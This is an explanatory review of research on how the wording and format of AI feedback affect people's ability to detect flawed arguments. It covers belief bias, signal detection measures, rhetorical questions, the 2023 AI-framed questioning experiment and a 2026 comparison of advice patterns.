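# How the way AI presents its claims affects people's ability to spot flawed reasoning

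## What counts as a flaw, a style and a detected flaw

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind current chatbots, learn from text and produce text. When a user asks an LLM whether an argument holds, it can answer with a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons, a question back to the user, a long derivation or an appeal to the user's feelings. Researchers study which of these forms help people notice a flaw in an argument and which make the flaw harder to see. Their work comes from psychology, logic and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use software), and describing it requires a few terms from each field.

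### Flawed arguments

An argument offers premises in support of a conclusion. The premises may be false, or they may fail to support the conclusion, and only the second failure is a flaw in the reasoning. Here is a case, adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*:

> All popes live in the Vatican.
> John Paul II lived in the Vatican.
> Therefore John Paul II was a pope.

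The pope argument has true premises and a true conclusion, but its logic is bad, because the same steps would make a pope of a Swiss Guard who lives in the Vatican. Logicians call a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The pope argument is neither valid nor sound. The encyclopedia also has an argument that is valid but absurd: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A reader who only compares conclusions with what they already believe will accept the pope argument and reject the toaster argument, and will be wrong about the reasoning in both.

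Finding a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion, as the example of the popes shows. Most everyday arguments are not meant to guarantee their conclusions. For example, a well-run poll of two thousand voters supports a claim about the electorate without making it certain. "Flawed reasoning" therefore means that the premises do not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Experimenters tend to use "sound" loosely, for any argument that lacks the flaw they are testing.

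Some flaws are common enough to have names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Experiments on AI and reasoning rely on a small set of fallacies. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) used five, with textbook examples, including these four. A faulty (or hasty) generalisation is concluding that all tall people love cheese after meeting one tall man who does. False causality is inferring that washing the car brings rain because it rains whenever you wash it. An *ad populum* argument treats a belief as true because many people hold it, and an *ad hominem* argument attacks the speaker rather than the claim.

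The fifth, the circular claim, restates its conclusion in different words as a premise, as in "she is a wonderful writer because she writes so well." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an argument is valid, because if the premise is true the conclusion must be. But it gives no reason that could persuade someone who doubted the conclusion. A test of flaw-spotting that counted only invalid arguments would therefore miss a standard textbook fallacy.

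### Presentation style, and the trouble with hints

Presentation style is how an AI output is presented, as distinct from what it claims. It includes whether the output is a question or a statement, whether it comes with an explanation, its length, layout, tone and stated confidence, and whether a label names an AI or a person as the author. None of these choices is neutral. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people interpret an unhedged statement as confident, so leaving confidence unstated is also a style choice.

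Emotion is a borderline case. Many collections of fallacies include the emotional appeal, but Chen and colleagues treat emotion as a separate dimension because a feeling can be justified, such as fear when the house is on fire. That seems the better choice for studying presentation, because a researcher can then add emotion to a flawed argument and test whether the flaw becomes harder to see.

Framing means putting the same or nearly the same content in a different form. The "nearly" causes a lot of trouble. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers of AI products, shows an example. The argument on the screen is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, since Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal. The AI's feedback asks whether the failure of one British bill means that no other government action could succeed. That is a question,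 certainly. It also points a finger at the exact spot where the argument breaks. The two ingredients come apart if one writes out the alternatives:

| | No pointer to the gap | Pointer to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement** | Check whether the conclusion follows. | The failure of one bill does not show that other measures would fail. |
| **Question** | Does the conclusion follow? | Does the failure of one bill show that other measures would fail? |

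Going down a column changes little besides the wording, while going across a row adds a hint. A study that compares the bottom-right cell with no feedback at all changes both together, so if its participants improve, we can't tell whether the question form helped. The verdict ("this argument is flawed") is a third element, and it appears in none of the four cells. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Microsoft illustrates, which turns the information behind an AI's classification of an argument into a question. The user gains a hint and loses the verdict at the same time. This may be fine as a product design, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

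Besides hints, questions can add content by carrying an unproved assumption. Answering either yes or no to "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?", for example, concedes past membership. Single words can also change a claim. Chen and colleagues told LLMs to make fallacious arguments more emotional while keeping the logic, and had student annotators check a sample of 200 results. The reasoning was preserved in 89% of them, but in only 74% when the instruction was to use vivid language, and the researchers dropped that technique before testing people. Some of the techniques they kept may also change claims. One of their examples turns "people who don't like K-pop are racist" into "people who hate K-pop are racist", which is more emotional but narrower, since plenty of people dislike the music without hating it.

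### Measuring detection

Suppose people read a mix of flawed and sound arguments and accept or reject each one. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed arguments they reject, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of sound arguments they reject. A high hit rate alone is weak evidence that someone can spot flaws, because a person who rejects every argument has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines the two rates. It assumes that every argument gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Flawed arguments give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so that the two groups form overlapping bell curves, and the reader rejects whatever falls beyond some cut-off. The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective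 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for people working with automated aids. A *d′* of 0 means that the person cannot tell the groups apart. The formula is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it: *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. Response bias is the position of the cut-off. A common measure of it is

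$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

which is positive for people who are slow to call an argument flawed and negative for people who are quick to.

Now imagine two AI tools that comment on arguments. Each has its own group of users, who judge ten flawed and ten sound arguments.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound arguments rejected | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
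| Correct judgements | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| *d′* | 0.524 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.37 | 0.842 − 0 ≈ 0.84 |
| *c* | 0.16 | −0.42 |

People catch more flaws with the second tool, but they are worse at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. Some of the change is greater suspicion, as the fall in *c* shows, but suspicion alone doesn't explain all of it. If the second group had kept a *d′* of 1.37 and only moved the cut-off until they rejected 8 of the 10 flawed arguments, they would have rejected 3 of the sound ones instead of 5.

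Ten arguments of each sort is very few. If the second group had rejected 4 sound arguments instead of 5, *d′* would have been about 1.10. Perfect scores are also a problem, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, so that 10 out of 10 counts as 0.95. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies this correction to people spotting hazards in photographs.

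*Beyond Belief* (2026) shows that suspicion can increase without any real gain in discernment. It tested warnings and other messages meant to make language models less gullible about misinformation. The subjects were models, not people, so the result illustrates the measure but is not direct evidence about human readers. Discrimination was scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of true from false. With one Llama model, three kinds of message moved *c* by 0.28 to 0.33 but moved discrimination by less than 0.005, which means the model became more sceptical of true and false claims alike. Some messages did better with other models. For example, a forewarning on its own raised discrimination by 0.061 in a Gemma model.

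A test needs sound arguments as well as flawed ones to separate discernment from bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their materials contain no genuinely fallacy-free arguments. Their participants could therefore never raise a false alarm, so a change in how many fallacies they report might come from either discernment or bias.

Experiments also differ in what counts as detection. In some, readers only judge whether an argument is flawed, while in others they have to name the fallacy. A reader who senses that the cheese argument is wrong but labels it false causality would be marked correct on the first task and incorrect on the second. For naming tasks, researchers often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss cases of a category or put the wrong cases into it. A drop in F1 may therefore mean that people overlook flaws or that they confuse one flaw with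 another.

### Overreliance and underreliance

People can respond wrongly to an AI's own judgement of an argument in two ways. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, since a person can distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer to meet a deadline.

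*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of counting overreliance, each used in ten studies. The first uses only the final answer, so anyone who ends up agreeing with a wrong AI counts as overrelying. The second also takes into account what the person thought beforehand. If a reader already believes a flawed argument is sound and keeps that opinion after the AI calls it sound, the first method counts this as overreliance, although the AI may have had no influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter rule, under which a person overrelies only by starting with the right answer and dropping it for the AI's wrong one. That rule doesn't classify reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

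The stricter count requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. But answering first is a well-known way to make people think harder (an example of "cognitive forcing"), so the procedure may reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure. Ordinary chatbot users don't commit to an answer before they read the reply. Reliance is also harder to count in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but ignores its recommendation has relied on it, and the standard measures can't settle that question.

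### Why ratings cannot stand in for performance

People's reports of whether they trust a system, like it or feel that they understand it can be misleading, although they would be much easier to collect. In an experiment from before the current chatbots, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI, wrong a quarter of the time, explained its answers in one of two ways. Inductive explanations showed four similar plates with known fat content. Deductive explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Every participant who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

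In the first experiment, with 183 people in the analysis, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say, instead of judging the food themselves. Researchers often used this kind of stand-in (or "proxy") task to evaluate explanations. Accuracy was 64% for both kinds. People preferred the inductive AI, by 62% to 38%, and trusted it slightly more.

In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Eighteen had no AI and got 46% right, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Among those 65, the earlier preference reversed, with 63% preferring the deductive AI, 65% trusting it more and 68% finding it more helpful. When the AI was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with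 deductive ones. Because the question was yes or no, every wrong answer in those cases agreed with the AI's mistake, so overreliance, measured by final answers, was 37% with inductive explanations and 52% with deductive ones. Despite this difference, people reported understanding the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation.

This evidence comes from one task, which involved food rather than arguments, and the key comparison rests on 65 online workers who each saw a handful of wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. The case is solid enough to show that ratings can be misleading, but not how often they are. Work on displayed AI reasoning has since found a similar mismatch between the format people prefer and the format that helps them. The review by Raees and Papangelis reaches the same conclusion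 about trust and confidence ratings in general. People can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, whatever its accuracy.

The reason the preference flipped is less certain. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the deductive lists took more mental effort to check, and that people with a decision to make could skip that effort and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this explanation. Eleven people did the actual decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the inductive explanations, as people had in the proxy task. They had probably read the explanations because they had to talk about them.

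## Laboratory psychology on why wording could matter

Long before chatbots, psychologists ran experiments that kept an argument's logic the same but varied whether people liked the conclusion, how easy the text was to read, or whether a sentence ended in a question mark. The theories behind these experiments are the main reason to expect presentation style to affect how well people spot flaws, though some of the classic results have held up much better than others.

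### Belief bias

People asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises tend to answer an easier question, whether the conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias. In the standard demonstration, *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), students read short passages containing two premises and judged whether a stated conclusion followed. If nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but that doesn't follow from these premises, because they leave open the possibility that cigarettes are the only addictive things.

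The table gives the percentage of conclusions that participants accepted as following from the premises.

| | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

When conclusions were believable, students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments exactly as often as valid ones. The sensitivity index, *d′*, was 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. In the third experiment, people were told twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, and the gap narrowed, with a *d′* of 0.90 for believable conclusions and 1.63 for unbelievable ones.

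In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations of why logic affects people's judgments more when the conclusion is unbelievable. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people don't understand that a conclusion has to follow from the premises, so when the premises neither prove it nor rule it out, they go with what they believe. Evans and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Their "false" conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, so people may have been less inclined to reject them than to accept the true ones.

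Researchers also disagree about whether belief damages discernment. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms trade off as the cut-off moves. They concluded that belief shifts the cut-off but does not affect discernment, and that the apparent difference in accuracy came from how earlier researchers had measured it. The simple *d′* formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true here. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) used the same kind of analysis and found that believability did affect accuracy, but only for complex arguments and not under time pressure. The bias towards believable conclusions is therefore well supported, while the loss of discernment seems to depend on the task.

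### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones at about chance. Ease probably has the most influence on isolated facts like these, which most readers had no way of checking, because an argument gives readers other grounds for judging.

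Even if easy text seems truer, difficult text does not seem to make people better at solving problems, though a famous experiment suggested it did. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three trick problems with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read the problems in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on the number of problems solved.

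A feeling of understanding can mislead people too. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step account of how each worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because people found, as they wrote, that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

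Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) extended the method to politics and reported that explaining how a policy would work made people's views on it less extreme. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate. Trying to explain something seems to help people notice that they can't, but it doesn't necessarily change their minds about it.

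### Reasons with nothing in them

A statement might persuade people just because it is phrased as an explanation. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this on 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first and gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" reason, which carries no information ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

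| People who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script (a favour plus a reason means yes) until the request takes some effort, when they start to listen. The famous jump from 60% to 93% amounts to five people, since 9 of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 with the empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, puts the standard error of that 33-point difference at 14 points. It rises to 19 points for the comparison behind the claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for big ones. Across small and big favours together, only half of the people who heard the empty reason agreed, but Gelman collects later retellings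 that leave out the big favours, including one by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copying machine experiment with different reasons. People complied less when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently paying attention to the content of the reason. Two further studies also failed to reproduce the original result. As Gelman recounts, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

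Tests with AI systems are similarly mixed. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. They reported that the empty explanations may have produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the study was small and measured only reported trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues measured behaviour by asking participants to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.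 These last two studies suggest that a bad explanation can reduce people's confidence in a system when they have reason to examine it.

### Rhetorical questions

A speaker can turn a statement into a question without expecting an answer. In an early experiment, Zillmann (1972) had people listen to a defence attorney's closing arguments, summarised either in statements ("But he never used his knife as a weapon before") or in questions ("But did he ever use his knife as a weapon before?"). Listeners recommended an average of 3.8 years in prison after the statements and 2.7 after the questions, according to Macqueen (1985), *The Effects of Three Levels of Rhetorical Questions on Information Processing*.

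Reviewers disagree about the follow-up by Zillmann and Cantor (1974). Macqueen writes that it failed to reproduce the finding, while Blankenship and Craig (2006), in *Rhetorical Question Use and Resistance to Persuasion*, count it as a successful replication. In their account, the attorney's questions shortened the recommended sentence if listeners started out sympathetic to the defendant and lengthened it if they didn't. Both descriptions may fit the same data, because the questions had an effect but didn't always help the attorney.

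Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker (1981) offered an explanation of when questions help. They played 160 students a radio editorial in favour of an extra exam that final-year students would have to pass before graduating. The arguments were strong or weak, the exam was planned for the listeners' own university or for a distant one, and the main points came as statements or as six rhetorical questions. This is what the questions did to persuasion, in Macqueen's summary:

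| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Distant university (low involvement) | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Own university (high involvement) | Less persuasive | More persuasive |

Petty and colleagues reasoned that students with nothing at stake were barely thinking about the editorial until a question prompted them to, which led them to notice how good or bad the arguments were. Students who faced the exam themselves, they reasoned, were already thinking, and the questions interrupted them. The weak arguments matter most for understanding how people spot flawed reasoning. In that case, the same six questions exposed the weakness to students with nothing at stake but helped to hide it from those who faced the exam.

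Blankenship and Craig later tested the low-involvement half of this pattern. They gave 115 students an editorial for nuclear power, a topic earlier work had found to be of low to moderate relevance to students. For half of them, three paragraphs each ended with a question such as "Wouldn't you agree...?" On a nine-point scale of attitudes to nuclear power, the students who read statements scored 6.43 after strong arguments and 6.11 after weak ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read questions scored 6.66 and 5.30. Most of the change came from lower scores after weak arguments, which looks a lot like better discernment.

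Nobody asked the students to identify a flaw, though, and the thoughts they wrote down while reading did not clearly show the same interaction. In Blankenship and Craig's second experiment, people who had read the version with questions held on to their attitudes more firmly when they then read an opposing message. If a question leads someone to think an argument through and accept it, that person may be harder to correct afterwards.

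Questions also affect what people think of the speaker. Macqueen cites one study in which tags such as "isn't it?" made speakers seem less confident and less persuasive, and another in which they made speakers seem more polite and more persuasive.

### Judging other people's reasons

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved more for arguing with others than for thinking alone. Speakers benefit from finding support for their positions, and listeners benefit from not being fooled. This would make people lax with their own reasons and strict with other people's.

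Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge an argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then later judged arguments that supposedly came from other people. One of these was in fact their own. Among participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was invalid. So they were both more suspicious of "someone else's" argument and better at telling whether it was valid. The figure excludes participants who recognised their own argument, and they may well have reasoned differently.

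Belief bias is a more serious problem for the theory. The students at Plymouth were also judging arguments they hadn't written, yet they accepted at least two-thirds of the invalid ones with believable conclusions. Mercier and Sperber can answer that listeners are wary mainly of claims they disagree with. That is plausible, but it means people lose the extra strictness when a speaker tells them what they already think. Evans objected in a commentary on the theory that reasoning also serves to think through possibilities and plan ahead. Even if reasoning has those purposes, people might still judge others' arguments more strictly.

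### One system or two

Much of this work assumes that people have a fast, effortless way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, effortful one (System 2) that can correct it. Persuasion researchers make a similar distinction between weighing the arguments and relying on cues such as the speaker's status. The recent term "cognitive surrender" extends the two-system picture to chatbots and refers to accepting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

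Both distinctions have critics. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, proposed that people weigh cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence. They argued that experiments seemed to show two routes partly because the arguments were long and difficult while the cues were short and easy.

The usual account of reasoning is that fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) produces an answer first and slower, deliberate thinking (System 2) follows, if at all. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, measured how long people spent inspecting the problems and argued that the two kinds of processing run in parallel, with extra time spent resolving conflicts between them. Bago and De Neys (2017) had participants answer immediately, under time pressure and while remembering a pattern, and then answer again after thinking it over.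 Most of those whose final answer was logically correct had given the same answer at first. If that is typical, slowing people down will help less than the usual account suggests.

More generally, social psychology has a poor record in large replication projects. Baumeister accepts this but suggests that some of the failures may have occurred because participants were not very engaged. That could matter here, since Petty and colleagues found that the effect of a question reversed depending on how involved the listener was.

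### Predictions for AI output

The safest prediction from belief bias is that people will miss flaws in an AI's argument mostly when they already agree with its conclusion, whatever the style. The order of presentation might matter too. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, point out that in the original spoken reports, belief had most influence on people who began with the conclusion, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. Chatbots often give the conclusion first, so putting the premises first might help, although people who start with the premises may simply be better reasoners.

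LLMs write fluent prose even when their reasoning is poor, so the research on fluency suggests that readers will give that reasoning some undeserved credit. Making the text harder to read is unlikely to fix this, since the finding that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning failed to replicate. Empty reasons, if they persuade readers at all, should be most persuasive when little is at stake.

The theories make conflicting predictions about questions. Petty and colleagues' work suggests that an AI that phrases its points as questions should help someone who is skimming an argument but distract someone who is already thinking hard about it, such as a patient weighing up a treatment. But the questions they studied were meant to persuade, and nobody had to answer them. AI-framed questioning asks about a specific gap in the argument and gives the user time to respond, so it may not interrupt thinking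 in the same way.

People are good at finding flaws in someone else's reasons but lenient with their own, according to the argumentative theory, which suggests having the AI state its case for users to criticise. The illusion of explanatory depth is a reason to have users do the explaining instead, because otherwise they won't notice what they don't understand. The result may depend heavily on how the AI words its question. Users asked "How would this policy lead to that result?" have to describe a mechanism and may find that they can't, while those asked "Why do you think so?" can simply defend what they already believe.

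## Experiments that turn an AI's statement into a question

The main evidence that an AI can help people find a logical flaw by asking about it comes from a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, which introduced AI-framed questioning. Participants who got questions recognised flawed statements better than those who got explanations. The experiment does not establish why, and later studies that asked people questions in other tasks have found much less benefit.

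### Verdicts and questions about the same flaw

Danry and colleagues showed 204 people socially divisive statements written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each statement made a claim and gave a reason for it, and participants judged whether the reasoning was logically valid. Some participants got no help. Others got an AI system's verdict on the statement and an explanation of that verdict (a "causal explanation"). The rest got the same information from the system as a question, without the verdict.

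The table shows the three conditions for the statement about Britain's 2010 Equality Bill. The explanation illustrates the type, while the question paraphrases the one participants saw.

| Group | Feedback on the claim that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, since the 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal |
|---|---|
| No feedback | None |
| Causal explanation | This is logically invalid, because the failure of one bill does not show that other government actions would fail. |
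| AI-framed questioning | If one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, does it follow that other government actions cannot? |

People who saw questions judged the flawed statements more accurately than people in either of the other groups, and both differences were statistically significant. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people want more information before they made up their minds. (It gives the number of participants as 210.)

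It is surprising that questions beat explanations, though not that they beat no feedback. The AI was always right, so anyone who followed its verdicts would have got every statement right. The people who saw verdicts and still did worse must have underrelied on the AI, overruling it on some of the flawed statements. The questions seem to have helped because people resisted them less.

Microsoft recommends AI-framed questioning to reduce overreliance, but an experiment in which the AI never made a mistake can't measure overreliance. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and it tells designers to test them with their own users.

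The topics were divisive, so many participants who overruled a correct verdict probably agreed with the flawed argument's conclusion and took the verdict as an attack on their opinion. A question lets readers come up with the objection themselves, and they should accept it more easily if people are as lenient with their own reasons as Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking participants for their opinions beforehand. If it is right, the advantage of questions over explanations should be largest among people who already agree with the conclusion.

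*A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, a news article by Melissa Heikkilä, took the finding further by presenting the method as one way around chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods as facts and reason inconsistently. But the questions in the experiment came from a system that had classified every argument correctly. A chatbot would have to detect a flaw in its own argument before it could ask a useful question about it, and it would then do better to fix the argument. The method makes more sense when one system checks text from another source, such as a different model, a newspaper or a politician.

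### Question, hint or time to think

The words *one* and *other* in the question about the Equality Bill hint at the gap in the reasoning. Without them, the question would be something like "Does the repeal of the 2010 Equality Bill show that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity?", and readers would have to find the gap themselves.

Britain never repealed the bill. Parliament passed it as the Equality Act 2010, which is still the main law against discrimination in Great Britain. The AI's question also draws readers' attention away from this error, because it assumes that the bill failed and is only about what follows from that. This is fair in a test of logic, where the truth of the premises doesn't matter, but a reader could answer the question perfectly and come away with a false belief about British law.

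AI-framed questioning gives people a hint, phrases it as a question, and probably gives them some extra time to think. Any of these could explain the improvement over no feedback. The comparison with causal explanations is more informative because explanations contain the hint too, so the hint can't be the whole reason questions did better. But the explanations also included a verdict, and the questions didn't. Perhaps people dislike verdicts, and the plain statement "the failure of one bill does not show that other measures would fail" would have worked just as well as the question.

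Separating these ingredients takes more conditions than the 2023 experiment had:

| Compare this feedback | With this feedback | To find the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| The failure of one bill does not show that other measures would fail. | Does the failure of one bill show that other measures would fail? | The question form |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Does the failure of one bill show that other measures would fail? | The hint |
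| This is invalid, because the failure of one bill does not show that other measures would fail. | The failure of one bill does not show that other measures would fail. | The verdict |
| No feedback, answer at any time | No feedback, answer only after a delay | Thinking time |

Such an experiment would have to be large. When two groups have *n* people each, a common rule of thumb says that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if it is at least

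$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. With 204 people in three equal groups, *n* is 68 and the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 0.48, which is a big effect for a change in wording. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group, and 0.1 would take nearly 1,600. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, since only the larger estimates reach significance. The true advantage of questions over explanations may well be smaller than it looked in 2023.

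Extra thinking time is a weaker explanation for why questions help than it seems. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier work on deliberate delays and other "positive friction" in software. In one study, coloured highlights on doubtful passages slowed readers down and encouraged them to check the text, but people kept skimming when there was too little friction and found the highlights a burden when there was too much. A pause may therefore help some readers, but Bago and De Neys found that most people who end up with the right answer to a logic problem had it from the start. A pause probably helps most when people also have something specific to think about, in which case the hint accounts for part of the benefit.

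The experiment's result also concerns flawed statements, but a useful method has to leave people's judgement of sound ones intact. In ordinary conversation, "does it follow that...?" usually suggests that it doesn't. Readers who notice this may start to doubt good arguments as well. Suppose that people reject 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones without any help, which gives a *d′* of about 1.10. If questions raise the share of flawed arguments they reject to 75% and change nothing else, *d′* rises to about 1.52. If the questions also raise the share of sound arguments they reject to 35%, *d′* is about 1.06, slightly lower than without the questions, even though people catch more flaws.

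### Eight ways of wording advice

No one seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment with current models. The closest later study of wording is *It Matters How You Say It* by Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), which compared eight "rhetorical patterns" of advice, including questions. Its 98 participants judged factual claims rather than arguments. Each spent about an hour on 40 claims from a dataset of true and false statements that people had written based on Wikipedia. For each claim, participants first answered true or false and rated their confidence. They could then submit that answer or ask for advice, after which they could revise it. They learned immediately after submitting whether they were right. They asked for advice 77% of the time.

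The researchers wrote all the advice by hand, starting from the Wikipedia passage that settled whether the claim was true. The table gives an example of each pattern and shows whether accuracy rose significantly after the advice, with the *p*-values corrected for the number of tests.

| Pattern | What the advice did | Significant gain in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Stated the key fact directly | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
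| Scaffold explanation | Reasoned step by step: the Great Wall only had to withstand small arms, so it didn't need reinforced concrete | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Triggering distrust | Mixed facts with absurdities: noble gases are odourless and also generous | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Information distortion | Left out the key detail: Martin Van Buren was president, but not which one | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
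| Intentional misleading | Argued for the wrong answer: *How I Met Your Mother* has producers in Hollywood, so surely it is set in Los Angeles | Yes (*p* < 0.05) |
| Interpretive alternative | Raised other possibilities: could Ty Cobb have been born in the country of Georgia? | No (*p* = 0.064) |
| Alternative framing | Distracted with side facts: Daniel Rutherford *called* nitrogen "noxious air" in 1772 | No (*p* = 0.088) |
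| Socratic questioning | Asked about missing information: how are Nike and ASICS connected? | No (*p* = 0.57) |

Across all the claims, people got 56% right before advice and 72% after it. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points with scaffold explanations, 18 with the absurdities, 13 with the distorted information and 10 with alternative framing. Sabouri and colleagues rank the scaffold explanation first in one place and the Oracle first in another, but they clearly rank Socratic questioning last.

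People revised their answers less often after a Socratic question than after any other kind of advice. Revisions towards the truth outnumbered revisions away from it by only 6.7% of the total, compared with 55.8% for the Oracle. Participants also took 18 seconds longer per claim with Socratic questions than with the Oracle. Their confidence rose, as it did with every pattern, even though they didn't get more answers right.

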